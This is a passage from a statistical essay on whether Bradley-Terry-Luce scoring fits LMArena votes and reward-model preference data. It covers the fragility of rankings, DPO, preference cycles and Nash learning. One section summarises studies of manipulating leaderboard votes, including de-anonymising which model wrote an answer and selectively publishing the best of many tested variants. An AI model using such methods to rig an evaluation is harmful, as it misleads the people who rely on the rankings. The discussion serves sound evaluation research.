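The votes also can't include direct comparisons between unreleased variants, because every battle must include a public model. A company that tests several variants must therefore compare them through their results against public models. The better variant may well score higher, but if siblings behave as they did in the older data, the scores will understate how often it would win a direct comparison.

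The usual test cutoffs also assume a schedule of battles fixed in advance, whereas LMArena has used earlier results to choose pairs. Under an earlier policy, it gave a model more battles the higher its score and the wider its confidence interval. Bakshi and colleagues point out that the likelihood remains valid, because the choice of pairs depended only on votes already observed. This justifies fitting scores by maximum likelihood, but not using the usual cutoffs. The distortion is probably small for pairs with hundreds of votes. It could matter more for Makur and Singh's statistic, which gives sparsely sampled pairs as much weight as the rest.

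One response is to publish the BTL score alongside a measure that doesn't depend on BTL. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), people play two AI-built browser games and vote for the better one. The paper reports each system's plain share of wins next to its BTL score, which it expresses as an expected win rate against the average opponent. It weights each vote by the inverse of the chance that its pair was drawn. The plain share doesn't assume that each system has an underlying strength but, like any Borda score on incomplete data, it tends to be higher for systems that faced weak opponents.

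### How few votes decide first place

Huang and colleagues asked whether removing a handful of votes could change the top of a ranking. There are too many subsets of votes to check them all, so their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and fits BTL again to check that the ranking changes. The method can miss smaller subsets that would also change the leader, so the numbers below are upper limits on how many votes must be removed to do so.

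| Data | Judges | Results removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA games | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the first row, the two votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without them it moved ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview.

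A reversal caused by removing two votes mostly shows that the two models were effectively tied. For a model with 5,000 decisive votes, removing one loss to a much weaker opponent raises its score by about 0.2 points, while the standard error of the score is between 5 and 6 points. Removing two votes can therefore only reverse a lead much smaller than the standard error. Removing roughly 90 well-chosen votes, or 0.16% of the total, would erase even a lead of two standard errors. Rankings would be this fragile even if the votes followed BTL perfectly, so their fragility is not evidence against BTL.

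Confidence intervals don't remove the problem entirely. Huang and colleagues also found rankings in which the intervals left a single model in first place, but removing a small fraction of the votes changed that. They suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged answers to carefully designed questions. But MT-bench also includes only six models, and they find that robustness depends on the gap in scores, so a wide gap between first and second place could fully explain its robustness. Neither human nor AI judges gave consistently more robust rankings.

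### Biased, selected and manipulated votes

Votes can follow BTL exactly and still give a misleading ranking. Suppose three models are equally good, but one always writes longer answers, and the extra length multiplies its odds of winning by 1.5. It then wins 60% of its battles against each of the others, and strengths of 1.5, 1 and 1 fit perfectly, so no amount of data would lead a correct test to reject BTL. The test would also miss an attacker who doubled one model's odds against every opponent, because raising that model's rating by 120 points would fit the altered votes equally well.

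Huang and colleagues review several studies of such attacks. One found that a few hundred manipulated votes among 1.7 million could change the top ranks, and another that an attacker can recognise which model wrote an answer despite the anonymity. In a third, replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five ranks. Random votes cause a slight departure from BTL. In the triangle with win rates of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.845, the same replacement would leave the third rate 0.8 percentage points below what BTL requires given the other two, which is too small a gap to be a useful warning.

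*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, criticised Arena for sampling models unequally and for private testing, which lets a company try many variants and publish only the best. It argues that BTL scoring assumes an unbiased sampling process and a network of comparisons that links every model to every other. The second assumption is necessary, but the first is too strong if it means that all models need equally many battles. Unequal sampling makes some scores less precise, but it doesn't shift them systematically unless BTL fails.

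In its reply, Arena says the claimed advantage of more than 100 points from private testing came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive. A simple calculation supports the size of this estimate. If a company tests 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the best will score about 14 points too high by luck, or 11 to 12 if a third of the votes are ties. Another 3,000 votes for the chosen variant would halve this excess. A model with an 11-point lead would win 51.6% of decisive votes. That makes little difference in a single battle but is enough to change the order of models near the top.

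Arena also argues that when variants really differ, choosing the best one is what a benchmark is for. That is fair for the published model, but a company with 50 attempts still has an advantage over a company with one. On sampling, Arena confirms that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. It disputes the critics' figure of 8.8% for open models and puts their share at 40.9%. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The current policy applies a preliminary label to any model tested anonymously before release, but doesn't specify how many new votes are "enough".

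A goodness-of-fit test can't settle this dispute. Under BTL, once we know the schedule and every model's total wins, the models' strengths don't affect which opponents those wins came against. A company that picks its luckiest variant by total wins therefore raises its score without changing the pattern of wins that the test examines. To detect this bias, we need a record of how many variants the company tried and a comparison of the chosen variant's votes before and after its release.

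## What can such a test say about reward models trained on human preferences?

A reward model scores responses to prompts, so each response is an item. On a leaderboard, the same AI models are compared thousands of times. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a typical preference dataset compares each response with just one other, and only once. This sparsity largely determines what a test of the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model can show.

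### From the BTL likelihood to a training loss

Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The reward takes the place of the score s_i, so under BTL the probability that a person prefers y to y′ is

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

The likelihood of a dataset is the product of these probabilities over all the recorded choices. Taking the logarithm, changing the sign and averaging gives the usual training loss:

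loss = average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the response that won and y_l the one that lost. A pair with equal rewards contributes 0.69 to the average. If the winner's reward is higher by 1 the contribution is 0.31, and if the loser's is higher by 1 it is 1.31. Minimising this loss is maximum likelihood for BTL, except that a neural network computes the scores from the text instead of giving each item its own parameter.

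*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, uses this loss. Reinforcement learning then trains a language model to produce responses with high rewards, while a penalty with weight β keeps the model close to its starting point.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, remove the separate reward model. Let π_ref(y | x) be the probability that the starting model gives response y, and π(y | x) the probability after training. The best π under the penalty is proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

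r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the difference between two rewards. Substituting this difference into the BTL loss gives a loss for the language model itself. With β = 0.1, expressing a 70% preference for one response means raising its probability relative to the other's by a factor of about 4,800.

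Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this form can represent every BTL reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore relies on the same assumption, and the results below about the observation graph also apply to DPO.

### A graph without loops

Suppose each of m prompts has two responses, compared only with each other. The graph has 2m items, m observed pairs and m components, so the number of loop constraints is

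m − 2m + m = 0

If people prefer y to y′ with probability q, a reward of log(q/(1 − q)) for y and 0 for y′ reproduces q exactly. The rewards for every other prompt's pair can be set the same way. Without further assumptions about the reward, no results can contradict BTL, no matter how many prompts there are or how many people judge each pair.

| Design for m prompts | Items | Observed pairs | Constraints |
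|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses, one comparison | 2m | m | 0 |
| One response against each of three others | 4m | 3m | 0 |
| Three responses, all pairs | 3m | 3m | m |
| Four responses, all pairs | 4m | 6m | 3m |
| Nine responses, all pairs | 9m | 36m | 28m |

If people judge each pair in both orders, a test of the first design could still reject plain BTL because people favour the answer on the left, but it could not detect a cycle.

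If each pair had one vote and every response could receive any reward, the model would overfit completely, because the loss approaches zero as the winner's lead in each pair grows without limit. Useful training depends on the network being limited in how freely it can score each response separately.

Sun and colleagues suggest comparing responses to different prompts, which the BTL formula allows. This connects the graph but adds few loops unless people judge each response many times. Suppose there are 10,000 prompts with two responses each, and each response is compared with the other response to its prompt and with one randomly chosen response to another prompt. Every response is then compared with two others, so the graph consists of closed rings. There will be only about five rings, so the 20,000 comparisons yield about five constraints, mostly on very long rings.

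### What held-out accuracy and calibration check

A real reward model can fit badly even when the graph has no loops, because it scores every response with the same function. For example, if the reward is a weighted sum of d features and the features vary enough, m comparisons leave m − d constraints. A poor fit then contradicts the joint assumption that BTL holds and the reward has that form.

The two are hard to separate. Suppose a reward function depends only on whether a response is short, medium or long. On a thousand prompts, people prefer short responses to medium ones 70% of the time. On another thousand they prefer medium to long at the same rate, and on a third thousand, long to short. No function of length alone can fit all three results. But the prompts may be requests for facts in the first group, explanations in the second and stories in the third. A function that also depends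 on the prompt can then fit all three, so the misfit would show that length is not enough, not that BTL fails for any prompt.

Held-out accuracy, the share of new choices for which the preferred response has the higher reward, checks BTL even less directly. In the triangle with probabilities 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, the BTL fit has the right favourite in each pair, so its accuracy is 76.7%, the highest possible. In a cycle with 70% on each leg, the best ranking gets two favourites right and one wrong, so its accuracy is 56.7%, compared with 70% for someone who knows the true probabilities. Accuracy can therefore reveal cycles but not departures that leave the favourites unchanged.

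Even a cycle may be hard to recognise in practice, because nobody knows the best possible accuracy. InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labellers whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of other labellers' choices. Labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally difficult, that agreement would imply that labellers split 84–16 on each pair, so the best possible accuracy would be 84%. If labellers were unanimous on 45% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, it would be 73%. The reward models' 72.4% could therefore be close to the best possible accuracy or more than ten points below it.

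Predictions are calibrated if, for example, responses given a 70% chance of winning win 70% of the time. Calibration can be excellent even when BTL is badly wrong. For the 70% cycle with equal numbers of comparisons, the BTL fit predicts 50% for every pair. If each pair's responses appear in random order, the first response wins half the time overall, so the predictions are perfectly calibrated.

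Calibration can also fail when BTL is true, because some reward models use a modified loss. *UltraFeedback* (2023) subtracts a margin, equal to the difference between the two responses' ratings, from the winner's reward lead inside σ. If people split 70–30 on a pair and the margin is 1 whichever response wins, the reward difference that minimizes the loss is 1.43 instead of 0.85. Reading 1.43 as BTL log-odds would give a preference probability of 81% instead of 70%.

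### Rankings turned into pairs

To collect comparisons faster, the InstructGPT team showed labellers between four and nine responses to a prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and their comparison graph has 28 loop constraints. However, pairs derived from one person's ranking or numerical ratings can never form a cycle, which limits their use in a test.

Preference pairs from the same prompt are not independent, since two of them can determine a third. The InstructGPT team found that shuffling such pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass over the data, so they processed all the pairs from a prompt together.

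Sun and colleagues derive BTL by assuming that each response has a true utility, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the higher total. If the biases follow a suitable distribution, the choices of a randomly drawn annotator follow BTL. Each annotator is perfectly consistent, so the randomness comes only from which annotator is drawn. Pairs from rankings then satisfy the loop rule when pooled over many annotators, but the three pairs in a triangle do not vary independently because they come from the same annotator's ranking.

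A test can still use comparisons taken from rankings if it treats each ranking as one observation. When three responses are equally good, the variance around the loop is a third of what the same number of independent judgements would give, as with the inferred answers described earlier. A test that uses the correct standard error can therefore detect cycles in pooled preferences more easily from rankings than from independent judgements.

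Rankings also limit how strong such a cycle can be. Every ranking is consistent with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three pooled probabilities sum to at most 2, and if they are equal, each is at most two-thirds. The same limit applies if each person follows BTL with some noise, because any BTL model is equivalent to drawing a ranking at random. So if judges were randomly assigned to pairs and all three probabilities were 70%, the cycle could not come from pooling people who each follow BTL. Some people would have to judge a response differently depending on which response it was paired with.

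### Data that would permit a test

The smallest useful design takes three responses to one prompt and collects repeated judgements of all three pairs. Several details matter:

- Different people make the repeated judgements, and no one judges two pairs from the same loop.
- Each pair appears equally often in both orders, and the data record which response came first.
- The researchers assign judges to pairs at random and fix the number of judgements in advance.

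When the listing order is recorded, each prompt gives one loop constraint and three order constraints. A study of cycles in one person's preferences would need that person to judge all three pairs on separate occasions, and the analysis would have to allow for their memory of earlier judgments.

The table shows roughly how much data would give a test at the 5% significance level an 80% chance of detecting cycles. The figures apply when the responses to each prompt are about equally good, one response in every pair is preferred 55% of the time, and these preferences form a cycle whose direction varies between prompts. The test adds up the evidence over all prompts.

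| Judgements per pair | Prompts needed | Total judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,000 | 42,000 |
| 5 | 740 | 11,000 |
| 20 | 50 | 3,000 |

The test has to distinguish real departures from chance within each loop, so repeating the same pairs takes far fewer votes than adding prompts. But fifty prompts cover fewer kinds of request, and cycles might occur only for some kinds. The usual practice of collecting one vote on each of many new pairs is useless for this test, though it is sensible for training.

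Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use three public datasets that come closer to what such a test needs. Jester contains people's ratings of jokes, and Sushi contains their rankings of types of sushi, so both can reveal cycles in pooled preferences but not in individual ones. Only the third, MT-Bench, concerns chatbot responses. Six models answered the same questions, so the comparisons between their responses form loops. But the dataset has only 3,355 human votes for 80 questions with two turns each and 15 pairs of models, or about 1.4 votes per pair of responses. Pooling the votes by model would give more votes per pair, but it would test preferences between models instead of responses.

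A test also needs people's original labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses BTL as a "smooth surrogate" for partly intransitive preferences, and its curation process looks for cycles in the labels. Where a cycle contradicts a reward model aligned with human judgements, the process corrects or down-weights the comparisons responsible. This may produce a better reward model, but a good BTL fit to the curated data would partly result from these changes.

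### Evidence of cycles and disagreement

Dong and colleagues express the loop rule as a "cycle sum" of log-odds, which must be zero for any reward. In their example, people prefer y1 to y2, y2 to y3, and y3 to y1, each with probability two-thirds, so the cycle sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.08. The best-fitting reward gives all three responses the same score and has a loss of 0.693 per comparison. Predicting the true probabilities would give a loss of 0.637.

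This excess loss has two parts. A reward model first converts each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and must give the same reward to responses with the same embedding. The first part of the loss comes from merging these responses. The second part comes from preferences that no reward can reproduce even after the merging. If the embedding merges y1 and y3, the remaining average preferences are all 50%, so the whole excess of 0.057 belongs to the first part. If the embedding distinguishes all three responses, the whole excess belongs to the second part.

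This split could help explain why a reward model fits badly, but Dong and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from it. They argue that a richer embedding can increase the total loss, and in their experiments the total is often lowest at an intermediate size. However, if each embedding keeps all the distinctions of the previous one, a richer embedding can reproduce every reward that the poorer one allowed, so the lowest achievable loss on the same data cannot rise. An intermediate minimum must have another cause, such as a restriction on the rewards, incomplete fitting or embeddings that lose some of the earlier distinctions.

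A more familiar reason for BTL to fail is that people have different preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that hidden types of annotator cannot be identified from pairwise preferences alone, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses. Several comparisons known to come from the same annotator would provide similar information.

A BTL model fit to everyone's comparisons is not valid for each person, but if every pair of responses is compared equally often, it still ranks the responses by their average win rate. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) therefore overstates the problem when it concludes that BTL wastes data because keeping the assumption valid would mean using only one person's preferences.

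*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports tests that reject every model with a single ranking and independent noise. The tests used choices made by language models, so they cannot substitute for tests on human data.

### When the correct order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency, and need not predict preference probabilities. If a system samples many responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, any increasing transformation of the reward leaves its choice unchanged.

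This allows a simpler training method, in which a classifier takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won or lost its comparison. The predicted log-odds of winning serve as the reward. With enough data, this amounts to scoring a response by its win rate against the responses it happened to be compared with, much like a Borda score.

Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs with six base language models, using each method to choose the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better, but the BTL loss did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Comparing responses to different prompts also improved the results, especially when the responses to a single prompt were similar in quality.

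These results don't show whether human preferences follow BTL, because the annotators were simulated. An existing reward model supplied the true scores, and σ turned the score differences into choice probabilities. The labels therefore followed BTL exactly, yet the classifiers often beat the BTL loss. If another method predicts better on limited data, that is not evidence against the BTL model, since the method may just make smaller estimation errors.

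Some kinds of training also depend on the sizes of the differences between rewards, not just their order. Suppose two responses are equally likely at the start and people prefer the first 70% of the time. With the BTL reward, reinforcement learning with the usual penalty and β = 0.5 raises the first response's share to 84%. Doubling all the rewards keeps the order but raises the share to 97%. Changing β could undo the doubling, but not a transformation that stretches some reward differences more than others. Choosing the best of 500 responses cannot reveal this problem because it uses only the order.

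### Models that allow cycles

A general preference model takes two responses and predicts which one people prefer, without giving either a score. Ranking 100 responses this way means evaluating 4,950 pairs. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes this quadratic growth in computation as prohibitive and proposes separating the transitive part of preferences from the cyclic part. Pair models can also have their own order effect, because a language model may respond differently if the two responses are swapped in its input.

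Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid most of the cost by giving each response a vector of 2k numbers. For k = 1, with vectors (u_i, v_i), the log-odds of i beating j are

u_i v_j − v_i u_j

This formula is the cyclic term of the earlier model that places items in a plane, without the separate scores. Swapping the responses changes the sign, so there is no order effect. Setting every v_i to 1 leaves u_i − u_j, which is BTL. With enough dimensions, the formula can reproduce any table of log-odds. Scoring 100 responses takes only 100 runs of the network and a little arithmetic.

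Zhang and colleagues report that their vector model was almost perfectly accurate on a cyclic dataset they built, where a BTL reward model did no better than guessing. This confirms that the vector model can learn cycles. They also report gains on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares the trained chatbots. The RewardBench gains need a different explanation, because that benchmark pairs one better response with one worse response for each prompt. Its graph has no loops, so a model that gives each response a single reward could get every pair right. The vector model presumably generalised better, perhaps because the extra dimensions helped it learn.

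If preferences can be cyclic, there may be no best response to train towards. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) treats training as a game between two policies, which are rules for choosing responses, possibly at random. A policy wins when people prefer its response to the other's. At the Nash equilibrium, neither policy can win more often by changing, so the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any rival.

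They illustrate this with three types of people. The first always prefers y2 to y1, the second y1 to y3, and the third y3 to y2, and each is indifferent between the other pairs. If the types are equally common, the pooled preferences form a cycle in which y2 beats y1, y1 beats y3, and y3 beats y2, each two-thirds of the time, and the equilibrium gives each response one-third of the time. If the first type makes up 32.3% of the population and the others 33.8% each, the equilibrium barely changes, but maximising a BTL reward means always choosing y1. If the first type were instead slightly more common than the others, the choice would switch to y2.

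That contrast is sharp only without reinforcement learning's usual penalty. The BTL rewards in this example are about 0.01, 0 and −0.01. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the trained policy would choose the responses 37%, 33% and 30% of the time, which is also close to even.

The equilibrium also doesn't generally reflect the diversity of preferences. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, the equilibrium without a penalty always gives that response, even though the other 49% disagree. It mixes responses when preferences form a cycle, not whenever people disagree. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) also starts from the problem that one reward may not summarise the preferences of varied annotators, and proposes a Markov chain instead. But any method that produces one policy for everyone has to compromise between people who want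 different responses.

Munos and colleagues make a stronger argument, that when BTL fails, the fitted reward depends on which responses the comparisons include. In the earlier example, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 55%, and B beats C 80%. Maximum likelihood puts B first when the three responses are equally common, but puts A first when A and B are equally common and C makes up less than two-sevenths of the responses. A language model that learns to avoid C could therefore reverse the order of A and B in the next round of data, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The equilibrium is A in both cases, because A beats each of the others.

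A learned preference model still has this problem to some extent, since it will be inaccurate for kinds of pairs it has rarely seen. Munos and colleagues tested their method on summarising text, with another language model as the judge, and consider the approach promising. Such a result can show that the training works, but not that human preferences contain the cycles that would make the method necessary.

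### When a failed test would matter for training

A departure from the model that preserves the order of the responses makes no difference when the system picks the response with the highest reward. Training with a penalty also uses the size of the reward differences, but a small misfit has a small effect. In the triangle with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, the misfit raises A's share in a choice between A and B from 84% to 87% when β = 0.5.

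An order effect is a reason to show each response first equally often, which takes almost no extra work, but it doesn't justify adopting a model that allows cycles.

Disagreement between groups can matter much more, even when the pooled data pass the test. In the earlier example of pooled judges, the BTL prediction was about 20 points away from each group's actual preference. If the groups want different things, the useful remedy is to let the reward depend on information about the user or the request. A more flexible model of the pooled preferences would fit the average better but still serve both groups badly.

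Abandoning the single reward makes most sense when the best responses form a cycle. The choice among them then depends on the sampling and on small differences in reward, so a developer could reasonably prefer an equilibrium or let users choose. A cycle among poor responses matters less because a trained model will rarely produce them. Poor responses can still affect the ranking of better ones, however, if the comparisons include many of them.

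Even if preferences follow BTL exactly, the policy with the highest average reward may not be the one people prefer most often, as Munos and colleagues emphasise. Suppose one policy always gives a response with reward 1, while another gives a response with reward 0 90% of the time and reward 20 the other 10%. The second has the higher average reward, 2 against 1, but people would prefer the first policy's response 66% of the time. This matters when a model cannot reliably produce the excellent response.

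Training also favors responses with higher rewards than the ones people have already compared, and no test on the old data can check whether BTL holds for these new responses. Developers can ask people to compare each new response with two or more earlier responses to the same prompt. If people have also compared those earlier responses with one another, the new comparisons close loops, so developers can use them both to improve the reward model and to test BTL.
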